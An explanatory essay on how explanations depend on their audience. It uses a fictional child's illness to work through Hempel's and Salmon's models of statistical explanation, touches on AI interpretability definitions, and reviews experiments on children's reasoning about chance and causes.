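# Understandable to whom? How explanations depend on their audience, and why a statistical explanation fails a child

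## Explanation, understanding and the person who asks

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or why things are as they are. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what such an answer has to contain. Psychologists study which answers people accept and what they learn from them. Computer scientists study explanation because they need to explain the behaviour of AI models, which learn from data and whose workings even their builders cannot work out just by inspecting them. Research in all three fields shows that a true and well-supported account can satisfy one person completely and be useless to another.

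Consider a seven-year-old girl who sat beside a sick friend at school. Her brother sat there too. Two days later she has a fever and he is fine, and she asks her father why she fell ill. He answers that 30 in 100 children who sit beside a sick classmate fall ill. (The family and the figure are both fictional.)

Statisticians can compare the rate in that sentence with the rate among children who sat elsewhere. If the second rate is much lower, they have some reason to connect the illness with the seat. They can also forecast that about 60 of 200 children in the same position will probably fall ill, which helps a school plan for absences.

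The girl can do very little with it. She may not see how a number about a hundred children applies to one. Even if she does, the number applies equally to her brother, so it cannot explain why she is in bed and he is playing outside. She also doesn't find out what, if anything, passed from her friend to her.

The explanation would also fail a statistician who asked the girl's question, because knowing what a rate is does not help when the rate is the same for both children. So it fails the girl only partly because she is seven, and partly because of what she asked.

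### Explaining, and explaining to someone

Philosophers call the thing someone wants explained the explanandum, and what someone else offers to explain it the explanans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces these terms to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In the example, the explanandum is that the girl fell ill, and the explanans is the 30-in-100 figure together with the fact that she sat beside her friend.

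Most why-questions also carry a contrast, an alternative that the questioner has in mind but usually leaves unspoken. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) showed that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be several questions. The questioner may want to know why Adam ate it and not somebody else, why he chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "He was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was giving the apple back, but a bad one if the alternative was a pear. The girl's contrast is her brother, and her father answered as if it were a child on the other side of the classroom.

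Understanding something means grasping it well enough to use it, for example to predict a new case. People can feel satisfied with an answer without understanding it. Similarly, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) notes that a student may memorise enough of a textbook to pass the exam and still fail at a related problem that the book does not cover.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Carl Hempel retold a newspaper story about a man who could not work out why his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. Hempel pointed out that a person might accept this explanation because he knows how a thermostat works, or might be just as content without knowing. Both people would stop asking, but only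 the one who knows about thermostats could be relied on to see that a lamp in the same spot would cause the same trouble.

With these terms we can separate two similar statements: "A explains X", where A is an account and X is the explanandum, and "A explains X to P", where P is a person. Hempel observed that explaining something, in the ordinary sense, means making it plain and intelligible to somebody, so a full statement has to mention who that is. An account may therefore work for one person and fail for another, and he listed several ways this can happen. The other person may not think that X needs explaining, may find the account unintelligible or unilluminating, or may follow it but find it irrelevant to what puzzled her. The account the girl received certainly did not address what puzzled her about her brother, and she may not have followed it either.

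Hempel compared explanations with mathematical proofs. A beginner in geometry may be convinced by an argument that a mathematician wouldn't accept as a proof, and may see no point in a proof that the mathematician finds illuminating. Whether an argument proves something *to* a person depends on that person's beliefs, intelligence, critical standards and idiosyncrasies. But mathematicians also have a notion of proof that doesn't depend on the audience, under which an argument either is or isn't a proof of a given sentence in a given theory. Hempel wanted a similar notion of scientific explanation.

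The claim that what counts as an explanation depends on the person asking, P, has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, whether A explains X *to P* depends on P. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hempel as agreeing with his critics about it. On the strong reading, there is no fact about whether A explains X until somebody specifies a P, or at least a context in which someone is asking. Philosophers still disagree about that, and an example of a puzzled child isn't enough to settle it. Hempel rejected the strong reading, and most of the tradition sides with him. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes the usual approach as a search for the right explanatory relations in the world, in which human interests and capacities play a marginal part, and argues for getting clear about communication first.

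### How audiences differ

The audience for an explanation is the person or group receiving it, along with what they know, which question they are asking and what they want the answer for. These last three are separate, and changing an explanation to suit one may not make it suit the others. People often treat all three as a matter of making the explanation "simple enough".

Listeners differ most obviously in what they know. A physicist can use the field equations of general relativity to explain why the sun bends starlight that passes close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this explanation may be highly illuminating to a trained colleague, while a layperson cannot make sense of it. Both may want to know the same thing. What listeners already know also affects how much is left to explain. The man with the cold house needed only one fact, which was where his television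 stood. Hempel also described the opposite case, in which a questioner already has all the relevant facts and laws and needs someone to show how the explanandum follows from them.

Two people can know the same things and still ask different questions, even in the same words. Van Fraassen discussed a mother who asks why her eldest son, the mayor of his town, has paresis, a brain disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If she is comparing him with her other sons, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. Now suppose someone asks about the same man just after hearing that everyone at his country club has a history of untreated syphilis. The syphilis no longer sets him apart from the people he is being compared with, and van Fraassen concluded that the question then has no answer, even though the disease and its cause are the same. The girl's case has the same structure.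 Sitting beside the sick friend may well help to explain why she fell ill and a child across the room did not, but it cannot explain why she fell ill and her brother did not. Rewording the explanation won't help, because she needs a different fact, one that was true of her and false of him.

Purpose is harder to see, since people rarely state it. Van Fraassen borrowed an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson in which several people explain the same road death. The physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder the brake block, and the town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. Each names something that contributed to the death and bears on his own work.

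Van Fraassen thought that simply adding all of these together to get a complete explanation misses something. The planner takes the faulty brakes as given and reasons that a clear view of the bend could have prevented the accident. The mechanic takes the shrubs as given and reasons that better brakes could have prevented it. Each holds fixed what the other imagines changing, so they compare the accident with different alternatives. A list of all the factors would include everything they mention, but someone would still have to decide which to vary.

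There is some experimental evidence that people's purposes affect how they judge explanations. Three studies in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) used explanations that cited the kind of thing something is, the process that produced it, or what it is for. People rated an explanation relatively higher when it supported the inferences their current task required, even though all the kinds of explanation on offer were warranted. These ratings are evidence about what people want from an explanation, but only indirect evidence about what they understood.

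Knowledge, question and purpose can vary separately. Suppose the school nurse and the girl's father have similar knowledge of infections. The nurse is deciding whether to write to the other parents, and 30 in 100 is almost exactly what she needs. The father is trying to reassure a child who suspects she did something wrong. The figure might help him a little too, if he could get her to see that plenty of children catch things this way and that it is nobody's fault, but it would still not answer the girl's question.

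### Understandable to which human?

The same problem arises in explaining an AI model's output, for example why it rejected a loan application or flagged a scan. Interpretability is the study of how to make AI models understandable to people, though many researchers prefer the word "explainability" and usage is not consistent. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gave an influential early definition. Starting from a dictionary entry for "interpret", it defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human".

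Doshi-Velez and Kim were trying to bring order to a loose field. Some researchers at the time showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules or formulas with only a few inputs, and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that both habits rested on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Their own definition made progress by including the person who has to understand the system. But it leaves open which person that is, and the statistician can understand a five-term formula that the girl can't.

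Doshi-Velez and Kim were aware of this, and later in the same paper they suggested that the user's expertise would affect what kind of explanation works. A clinician may take in autism and ADHD as a single unit by thinking of both as developmental conditions. Experts like this might even prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, so a shorter model may not always be more interpretable. A hospital ethicist might care more narrowly about whether decisions are made ethically. Doshi-Velez and Kim also listed the time available, since someone at a bedside has to understand quickly and a scientist may have days. They offered all of this as hypotheses for researchers to test and included none of it in the definition.

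More recent definitions do mention the audience. In a technical specification of September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) defined explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The change from "a human" means that anyone who calls a system explainable must say for whom.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation of a model more formally, as a representation of that model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. A model is explainable if there is an explanation that is accurate to the model, is in a language the audience can understand, and achieves the purpose. The accuracy requirement does not depend on the audience, so on this definition a loan applicant may need different words from an engineer, but both need an accurate account of the model.

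Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, has since gone further. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposed that a language model should help people understand it through conversation, while working out what the user knows and where the user is confused. They compare this to a teacher with a student. They acknowledge that the approach may sacrifice completeness and relies on the model being cooperative, so they think methods that inspect a model's internals may be a better fit for safety-critical work.

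Audiences for AI explanations differ in much the same ways as those in the road accident and the sickroom. Sokol and Flach give the example of a medical diagnosis, which one might explain to hospital staff through test results and to a patient through symptoms. They also note that an explanation to help an engineer debug a model will differ from one that justifies a refused loan. People also ask a model different questions. *GFGE* (2026) lists requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern, and an answer to one may be no use to someone who wanted another. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability work becomes more useful when researchers state their intended audience and the decisions they hope to support.

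An explanation designed for a particular audience may still not suit it. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested heatmaps, which use colour to show how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. Their 455 participants included people with visual impairments, and one of the colour schemes was designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. The visually impaired participants performed about as well as everyone else but were less confident. The researchers had expected the accessible colours to narrow that gap, but they did not, and in some cases they widened it. Confidence was a poor guide to performance anyway, since participants overall averaged 73 percent confidence and 51 percent accuracy.

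## What a statistical explanation says and what it leaves out

The father's answer is a statistical explanation, which means it cites how likely an outcome is given some factor, or how much more likely the factor makes it. Philosophers developed two main accounts of such explanations in the 1960s and early 1970s. Carl Hempel required an explanation to make the outcome highly probable, while Wesley Salmon required it to cite whatever changes the probability, by any amount. "30 in 100" is too low for Hempel's account. It does better on Salmon's once there is a second rate to compare it with, though that still doesn't help with the brother.

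### Hempel's demand for high probability

Hempel held that an acceptable answer to "Why did X happen?" must contain enough information for someone to have expected X. When a law has no exceptions, the answer can be a deduction from it. For example, all sodium salts turn a flame yellow and this crystal is a sodium salt, so it turned the flame yellow.

Few facts about illness are so regular, and for these Hempel proposed the inductive-statistical model. In his example, John Jones has a severe streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. The explanans consists of a statistical law, that people with this infection who take penicillin recover with a probability close to 1, and the fact that Jones is one of those people. His recovery does not follow with certainty, because the drug fails in a few cases, but anyone who knew both things would have had very good reason to expect it. The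 general form is:

- The probability of outcome G in cases of kind F is r.
- This case is of kind F.
- So, with strength r, this case has outcome G.

Hempel accepted a statistical argument as an explanation only when r, the probability it gave the outcome, was "fairly close to 1". He refused to name a minimum because any figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. A coin's one-in-two chance of heads is clearly too low to explain why a particular toss came up heads, but it can explain why 10,000 tosses produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because the probability of a result in that range is above 0.95.

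The same goes for exposed children. Suppose 200 of them each have a 0.3 chance of falling ill and, for simplicity, that one child's illness doesn't affect another's, though this is doubtful for an infection. The probability that between 47 and 73 of them fall ill is then about 0.96, so under Hempel's model, the school has a good explanation of why roughly 60 are absent. But the girl still has no explanation of why she is among them, because with a 0.3 chance of falling ill, she was more likely to stay well.

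The philosopher Michael Scriven used paresis, the brain disease in van Fraassen's example of the mayor, to argue against the high-probability requirement. Only people who have had syphilis get paresis, but few of them do. A doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should therefore predict that he will not get paresis. Yet if the patient does get it, Scriven argued, his syphilis explains why. Hempel disagreed, replying that the same reasoning would let us explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket.

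This comparison doesn't rescue the requirement, because buying a ticket explains why this man won and his neighbour, who had no ticket, did not. It can't explain why he won and the other ticket-holders lost. Peter Lipton treats paresis the same way in *Making a Difference*, as van Fraassen did with the mayor and his brothers. So Hempel was right that syphilis leaves something unexplained, but he had no good reason to conclude that it explains nothing. However rare paresis is, syphilis explains why the mayor developed it and a brother who never had syphilis did not.

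### Salmon's demand for a difference

High probability is not enough for an explanation either. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, gives the example of a man who takes vitamin C for a cold. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so his recovery is highly probable, and the argument has the same form as the penicillin one. But almost all colds clear up within a week anyway, and as Salmon understood the trials, vitamin C made no difference. Deductive arguments can fail as explanations in the same way. Every man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills aren't the reason. Salmon concluded that explanations aren't arguments, because a superfluous premise spoils an explanation without harming an argument.

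He built his own model on statistical relevance. Its definition starts from a reference class A, which is the group of cases under consideration, and an outcome B. A factor C is relevant to B within A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A),

that is, if B is more or less frequent among the members of A that have C than in A as a whole.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an explanation on this model starts with the probability of the outcome in the whole class. It then divides the class into groups with different probabilities, until further division would not change those probabilities, and finally identifies which group the case belongs to.

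To try this on the girl, suppose her school has 500 children, of whom 100 sat beside a sick classmate and 400 did not. Thirty of the 100 fell ill (30%), and so did 20 of the 400 (5%). In the whole school, then, 50 of 500 fell ill, which is 10%. Sitting beside a sick classmate is relevant, since 0.30 differs from 0.10, and the gap between exposed and unexposed children is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Exposure therefore passes Salmon's test of relevance, although it fails Hempel's test. (The full model also requires that no further division would change the rates, and here one would.)

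The 0.25 helps estimate how many of the illnesses the seat caused. If the exposed children would otherwise have fallen ill at the same 5% rate as the rest, about 5 of the 30 sick children would have been ill anyway, and the seat accounts for the other 25. The figures don't show which 25. The girl is probably one of them, but she may have caught her illness on the bus.

Her brother belongs to the same group, so an explanation of why he stayed well would contain the same information as an explanation of why she fell ill: the illness rates of 10% for the school and 30% and 5% for the two groups, and the fact that he sat beside a sick child. Sitting there would count as part of the explanation even though it lowered his chance of staying well, from 90% in the whole school to 70%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon accepted this, though he knew many people would find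 it odd. He thought that when one radioactive atom decays and another does not, nothing further distinguishes them, and we understand the improbable outcome as well as the probable one. A more radical view is that statistical theories explain only why outcomes have the probabilities they have, not why any single outcome occurs.

### Why her and not him

Lipton proposes that to explain a contrast like this one, we typically need a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other. The seat is not such a cause, and it would not become one if the 30% were 90% or if we collected the same two rates from a thousand more schools.

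Dividing the exposed group might reveal a difference between the children who fell ill and those who didn't. Suppose 40 of the 100 exposed children had the illness in an earlier year and none of them fell ill this time, while 30 of the other 60 did.

| Group | Children | Fell ill | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, had the illness before | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Exposed, never had it before | 60 | 30 | 50% |
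| Not exposed | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Whole school | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The 30% is an average of two very different rates. If the brother is one of the 40 and his sister is one of the 60, their father has a real answer for her. Her brother has had this illness before and she hasn't, and children who have had it don't seem to catch it again. If the brother is also one of the 60, this division doesn't help, and someone will have to look for another difference between him and his sister.

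Even in the first case, the explanation is incomplete. Half of the 60 fell ill and half did not, so if the girl next asks why a boy at her table is fine when he had never had the illness either, her father again has no explanation. Under Hempel's requirement, the new figures can explain why the brother stayed well, since nobody in his group fell ill. They cannot explain why his sister fell ill, since the probability in her group was only 0.5, the same as for a coin toss.

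The remaining 50% is probably a gap in what people know. Hempel insisted that a statistical explanation is not just an incomplete deductive one, and he pointed to quantum theory, where physicists have come to accept statistical laws as basic. But there is little reason to see a childhood infection that way. Salmon also applied his model to juvenile delinquency, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard causal models of such things are deterministic, with an "error term" for whatever the equations leave out. For the infection, such a term may cover how close the children sat, how long they sat there and who had washed their hands.

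### Which group to count

Every child belongs to many groups. The girl is a pupil of the school, an exposed child, an exposed child who has never had the illness, and perhaps an exposed child with red shoes. Each group has its own rate, and the problem of choosing which rate to apply to a single case is called the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". But as Salmon pointed out, statistics tend to become less reliable as the class gets narrower. Even the 40 children are a small group. If their true risk were 7%, a group of that size would still have no cases about one time in twenty, and dividing them by age and seat would soon leave two or three children in each group.

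Salmon's rule was to choose the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one that no further property would divide into groups with different rates. We estimate a man's chance of being alive in ten years from his age, sex, occupation and health, and ignore his eye colour and his car's number plate. Under this rule, the school would divide the exposed children by earlier illness but not by the shoes they wear. The class "exposed children who fell ill" has an illness rate of 100% but explains nothing, so Salmon allowed only divisions that someone could make without already knowing the outcome.

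He admitted that people rarely know whether they have reached such a class. They may suspect that some unknown factor divides the class further, or they may know the factor but find it too much trouble to measure, as with the exact forces on a tossed coin.

The choice of class raised a worse difficulty for Hempel. Suppose John Jones's streptococcal infection is of a strain that resists penicillin. Almost everyone who takes penicillin for a streptococcal infection recovers, but almost nobody with the resistant strain does. We can argue from the first fact that Jones is practically certain to recover, and from the second that he is practically certain not to. Both arguments have true premises, so whatever happens to Jones, one of them can be offered as an "explanation". Deductive explanations don't have this problem, because deductions from true premises never reach contradictory conclusions.

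Hempel's solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, an explanation must use the probability for the narrowest class to which accepted knowledge assigns the case, or for a wider class with the same probability. Doctors can use the general recovery rate to explain Jones's case only if nobody knows that he has the resistant strain. Hempel concluded that a statistical explanation of a particular event is "essentially relative" to what is known at the time. He meant the statements that science accepts, not what a particular listener knows, so an explanation acceptable for the father would also be acceptable for the girl.

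J. Alberto Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, thought this concession fatal. We can say what would make a deductive explanation a true one, and then ask separately how good our evidence is. Similarly, we need to know what a chair is before we can have good evidence that something is one. But Hempel held that there is no such thing as a true statistical explanation apart from a state of knowledge. So when he called an argument an explanation relative to what we know, he couldn't mean that we have good reason to believe it is a true one. Coffa found no hint in Hempel's work of what else he could mean.

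Coffa also noticed that on Hempel's view, learning more can leave us with no explanation. In his example, we want to explain a Texan philosopher's wealth by the rate of wealth among Texan philosophers. The rate may be different among those born at a moment when a Chinese mandarin sneezed. If we learn that our philosopher is one of them, we can no longer use the old rate. If there is always some further class like this, an all-knowing God would have no statistical explanations, because "He knows too much".

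Coffa's remedy was to require a connection by natural law and to treat differences in frequency as evidence of that connection. No law connects sneezes with money, whatever the records show. He borrowed another case from Scriven, in which an atom bomb falls on a bridge, but dynamite destroys the bridge a fraction of a second before the bomb goes off. The bomb already made the bridge's destruction certain, so the dynamite didn't change the probability, even though it destroyed the bridge. Coffa offered all this as speculation and conceded that the idea of a lawful relation was obscure.

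The children's case supports his main complaint. The brother's earlier illness protected him before anyone thought to ask about it, and when the father remembers it, he seems to discover an explanation that already existed. Maximal specificity is sensible advice about which explanation to accept on present evidence, but it is not an account of what an explanation is.

### The same rates from different causes

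Even a complete table of rates may not show what causes what. Covariation, in which two things occur together more often than they would by chance, can arise in several ways. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, uses the standard example of a barometer. A sharp fall in the reading is a good sign of a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both.

The school's figures have the same weakness. Ignoring earlier illnesses, suppose that the toys carry the germ at 75 of the 100 seats beside a sick child and at 50 of the other 400 seats. Of the children with contaminated toys, 40% fall ill, regardless of who sits next to them, and no other children do. That makes 30 cases in the first group and 20 in the second, which match the school's rates of 30% and 5%.

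Two sequences of events fit these numbers equally well. In one, the sick friend coughed on the toys and the girl caught the illness from them. In the other, the toys already carried the germ and infected both children, but the friend fell ill first. Either way, a child with a sick neighbour is more likely to be ill, and that connection disappears among children whose toys were all contaminated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that a chain in which A causes B and B causes C produces the same relations of statistical relevance as a common cause B of both A and C.

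The two histories differ on what would have prevented the girl's illness. Keeping the friend at home would have worked only in the first, while washing the toys just before the girl used them would have worked in both. To find out which history is right, the school needs evidence beyond these rates, such as a swab of the toys from before the friend fell ill. That evidence has to be about the mechanism, the finer causal steps by which a cause brings about its effect. Salmon later stopped trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms, and by 1984 he described it as tracing the causal processes and interactions that lead up to an event.

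### What the statistician already knows

A statistician can learn a good deal from "30 in 100", mostly because she knows what to ask next. She knows that the figure describes a group, and that every child in it might have the same risk, or 40 might have almost no risk while the other 60 have a 50% chance. When she sees the 5% for children who sat elsewhere, she will ask whether they differed in some other way. If most of them had already had the illness, where the children sat may account for little of the 0.25 difference in risk.

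She also relies on knowledge from outside statistics. She knows that some illnesses pass from one child to another, and that having an illness once can protect a child from having it again, so she would think to check earlier illnesses but not shoes. If she compared rates for everything the school has on record, shoes included, a few differences would turn up by chance, and she couldn't tell from the rates alone which to ignore.

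To say anything about this girl and this boy, she would also have to find out which of them has had the illness before. Their father probably knows and didn't think to mention it.

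## Why a statistical explanation fails a child

There are at least four possible reasons why "30 in 100" helped the girl so little. She may lack the words or arithmetic to follow it. She may follow it but have no concept of chance, so a rate doesn't sound like an answer to her. She may understand chance but still expect her illness to have a definite cause, which a rate doesn't provide. Or the trouble may have little to do with her age, because she asked about herself and her brother, and the rate describes a hundred children without distinguishing her from him.

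Each possible reason for the failure suggests a different remedy. A picture should help with arithmetic, and practice with games of chance might help with the concept. A child looking for a cause needs to hear about germs, and a child comparing herself with her brother needs to hear how the two differ. None of the studies below gave children a rate to explain their own illness, so we have to infer why such an explanation fails from experiments with toys, puppets and storybooks.

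### Words and arithmetic

The format of a number greatly affects what children can do with it. In *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?*, Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021) gave children problems like this one, set in Harry Potter's school. The probability that a student has a magic wand is 25%. Of the students with a wand, 80% also have a magic hat, and so do 80% of the students without a wand. If you meet a student with a hat, how likely is the student to have a wand?

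To solve this from the percentages, you have to divide 0.25 × 0.8 by the sum of 0.25 × 0.8 and 0.75 × 0.8. The same problem is much easier in counts. Out of 20 students, five have a wand, and four of those five also have a hat. Twelve of the other 15 have a hat. So 16 students have hats, and four of them have wands. With an icon array, a picture with one small figure for each student, a child can get the answer by counting hats and wands.

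Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006) had earlier given elementary-school children in Beijing ten such problems in percentages, and no child solved any of them. The later study, in Berlin, used counts instead. Some children got the counts in words only, and others also got the picture. An answer had to be exactly right to score.

| Who | Percentages | Counts in words | Counts with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
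| Children in Beijing | 0% | – | – |
| Second grade, about 7 years old | – | 10% | 25% |
| Fourth grade, about 9 years old | – | 34% | 59% |
| Seventh grade | – | about two thirds | – |
| Adults | 7% | 56% | – |

The figures are shares of problems solved. Those for second and fourth grade pool two studies, and those for adults are estimates from a meta-analysis. The rows come from different people solving different problems, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between percentages and counts is too large to dismiss. Individual scores also varied widely. Even with pictures, 18 of the 62 second-graders solved none of their six problems, and ten solved four.

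So a seven-year-old may well fail to understand a probability of 0.3, but the girl's father gave her a count, which is easier to understand, and she doesn't have to combine it with any other number. If she can count to a hundred, she can probably grasp that 30 children fell ill and 70 did not.

She would find it harder to compare two groups of different sizes. At her school, 30 of the 100 exposed children fell ill, and so did 20 of the 400 others. She might compare the groups correctly just by noticing that 30 is more than 20. But if 40 of 800 others had fallen ill, the same reasoning would mislead her, because 40 is more than 30 even though the others' rate would still be 5%. Pictures help here too. *Icon arrays help younger children's proportional reasoning* asked 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults to choose the set with the greater proportion of gold tokens, and found that the younger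 children benefited from seeing pictures rather than numbers.

A better format makes information easier to use but doesn't add any. If the father drew a hundred children and coloured 30 of them red, his daughter would easily see the rate, but she still wouldn't know why she was one of the red ones. If he also marked the children who had already had the illness, she might notice that none of those were red, but then he would have changed the content of his answer as well as its format.

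### A concept of chance

Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, who began the study of children's ideas about chance in 1951, concluded that children do not master the principles of probability until about 11 or 12. As the psychologist Weisz summarises their view, young children do not recognise random events as random and often think that even outcomes of pure chance depend on something else. If that is right, the girl is four or five years too young to understand her father's answer.

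Later experiments make this look too pessimistic. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked their second-graders simpler questions, such as whether more of the students with hats had a wand or lacked one, and the children did clearly better than guessing. Much younger children can use rates too. In *Young Children Infer Causal Strength From Probabilities and Interventions*, preschoolers watched blocks set off a detector that lit up and played music, and judged how strong a cause each block was by how often it worked. When the results of their own attempts conflicted with the overall frequencies, they trusted their own results. *What else could happen?* reports that even two-year-olds distinguish a cause with variable results from one that always does the same thing, and use the difference to predict what else a cause might do.

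Babies seem to be sensitive to proportions too, and in some research they look better at probability than adults. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, link this puzzle to the difference between learning from experience and learning from a description. Babies can't read, so researchers have to show them what happens, whereas they often give adults a paragraph of percentages. A baby's sense of proportion is therefore little help in understanding the sentence "30 in 100 children fall ill". Watching a hundred children sit beside sick classmates might help the girl, but she has seen only two, herself and her brother.

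A seven-year-old may not be able to say what chance is or calculate with it, but she probably understands it well enough to accept that some exposed children fall ill and others don't. But she may not accept this as a complete explanation.

### Looking for what stopped it

Pierre-Simon Laplace helped found probability theory, but he believed that nothing happens by chance. He thought that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew all the forces in nature. On his view, when a cause works only some of the time, there is another cause we haven't noticed. *Causal Determinism and Preschoolers' Causal Inferences* (Schulz, Sommerville and Gopnik, 2005) tested whether young children think the same way.

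In their first experiment, an experimenter showed 32 children, most aged four or five, that pushing a switch made a box light up. She told them that the switch worked only while a metal ring lay on the box. Then she took the ring off and pushed the switch again, and the box stayed dark. (The ring actually did nothing, and she had secretly stopped pushing the switch partway.) As far as the children knew, they could stop the light by removing the ring.

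The experimenter put the ring back and gave the switch to a colleague, who pushed it eight times. The box lit up every time for half of the children and only twice for the other half. The experimenter then opened her hand to show a small black object she had been hiding. It was a keychain torch, though no child recognised it as one. She put it on the table, took back the switch, and asked the child to stop the box from lighting up on the count of three.

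Of the 16 children who had seen the switch fail, 15 picked up the torch, aimed it at the box and pressed it, and one removed the ring. Of the 16 who had seen the switch work every time, two used the torch and 14 removed the ring. No child had seen the torch do anything. The children who used it seem to have concluded that something had been stopping the light, and that it may well have been the torch in the experimenter's hand.

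Both groups saw the same object come out of the same hand, so a liking for new objects can't explain the difference. In the second experiment, another 16 children watched the switch fail six times out of eight, but afterwards the experimenter mentioned that the switch only worked if you pushed it all the way. Now the colleague might have pushed it badly, so the children no longer needed a hidden obstacle to explain the failures. Only four used the torch, and 12 removed the ring.

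In the third experiment, Schulz and colleagues asked whether children object to chance in general or only in causes. They used a box with a flower on one side, a moon on the other, and a purple and a green light on top that looked like buttons. Three times, the experimenter showed 32 children that the flower turned red when she pushed the purple button, then turned the box round and showed them that the moon turned yellow when she pushed the green one. Then the moon turned a different colour, and the children had to work out which button was responsible. They had seen her use only the green button with the moon, and it had always turned the moon yellow, so choosing green meant accepting an unreliable cause. The children favoured purple, even when the new colour was blue, which neither button had produced before.

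Another 32 children saw the same lights and colours, but the experimenter said that the lights were on a timer, and she pointed at them without pushing anything. When the moon turned red, these children chose purple and green equally often. When it turned blue, they favoured green, the light that had gone on with the moon before. So children seem to accept that two things go together only some of the time, but resist the idea that one *makes* the other happen only some of the time.

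An expectation like this may appear very early. In *The invisible hand*, Wu, Muentener and Schulz (2013) showed toddlers a box with two handles, one that brought up a lollipop and one that brought up a cake. For half of the toddlers the handles later swapped results, and for the rest only the order changed. Then a human hand came up holding the lollipop. Toddlers of 18 to 24 months looked at it for an average of 13.7 seconds if the handles had been reliable and 8.2 seconds if they had not, as if the unreliable handles had led them to suspect that somebody was inside. Toddlers of 12 to 17 months showed no clear difference. Wu and colleagues caution that children may expect this reliability only of artefacts. That concern reasonably applies to all of these experiments, since people build switches and handles to work every time.

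The evidence on illness is thinner. In *Developing Explicit Understanding of Probabilistic Causation*, Grotzer, Duhaylongsod and Tutwiler (2011) cite a 1998 study by Charles Kalish in which 4- and 5-year-olds expected that if everyone in a classroom played with a sick child, either all or none of them would get sick. A child who believes this will find it very odd that her brother is well. The girl is older, but Grotzer and colleagues found similar thinking when they interviewed eight kindergarteners and second-graders over a school year about things like planting seeds, hatching eggs and a sweet machine that sometimes gave nothing. Most answered as if causes always work, though two accepted early on, and repeatedly, that a cause may work only sometimes. In an undergraduate thesis, *She Sneezed and the Germs Went Onto Him!*, however, Davis (2019) concluded that children can think probabilistically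 about catching an illness.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a child can keep track of how often a block works and still believe that each failure has a reason. The preschoolers who judged causal strength from frequencies were keeping track, and the ones who reached for the torch were acting on the belief that failures have reasons. It is less clear how firmly children hold this belief, or how many seven-year-olds still hold it about illness.

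If the girl does hold this belief, it serves her well. Sitting beside a sick friend is a bit like pushing the unreliable switch, which lit the box two times in eight. The children who saw the switch fail looked for something that was stopping it, and her brother's earlier illness, if he had one, is that kind of thing. The germs may also never have reached him, which would be like the switch being only half pushed. Her father's answer mentions neither possibility.

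### What the child already believes

Children do learn about causes from statistics, but how much they learn depends on what they already find plausible. Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths (2007), in *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?*, read preschoolers a story about a rabbit who is scared of show-and-tell. Every morning for a week, the rabbit feels scared, eats something different and gets a tummy ache. Only the fear is present every time, so the evidence suggests that fear is the cause. But young children usually don't believe that a feeling can make the body ill. In a matching story, a deer runs through cattails and a different second plant each morning, and gets itchy spots. The pattern of evidence is the same, but children find it easy to believe that a plant can cause itchy spots.

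After the deer story, all of the 4- and 5-year-olds blamed the cattails. After the rabbit story, half of them blamed the fear, compared with 12% of children who had heard only the last day. Among children between three and a half and four, 94% blamed the cattails but only 12% blamed the fear. The older children's 50% might have been guessing, since they had only two answers to choose from, so another version offered three possible causes. In that version, 55% chose the fear, well above the 33% that guessing would give. When they then heard about a puppy who was worried about starting school and had a sore stomach, 70% explained the sore stomach by the worry, compared with 30% of children who had not heard the rabbit story.

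This is good evidence that preschoolers can learn from a pattern that goes against their beliefs, though they learned less from it than from one that fitted them. But the pattern was perfect, with seven tummy aches in seven mornings, which is far from a rate of 30 in 100. The story also included nothing about how fear could upset a stomach, and Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths thought children would probably learn more readily from evidence combined with a plausible process.

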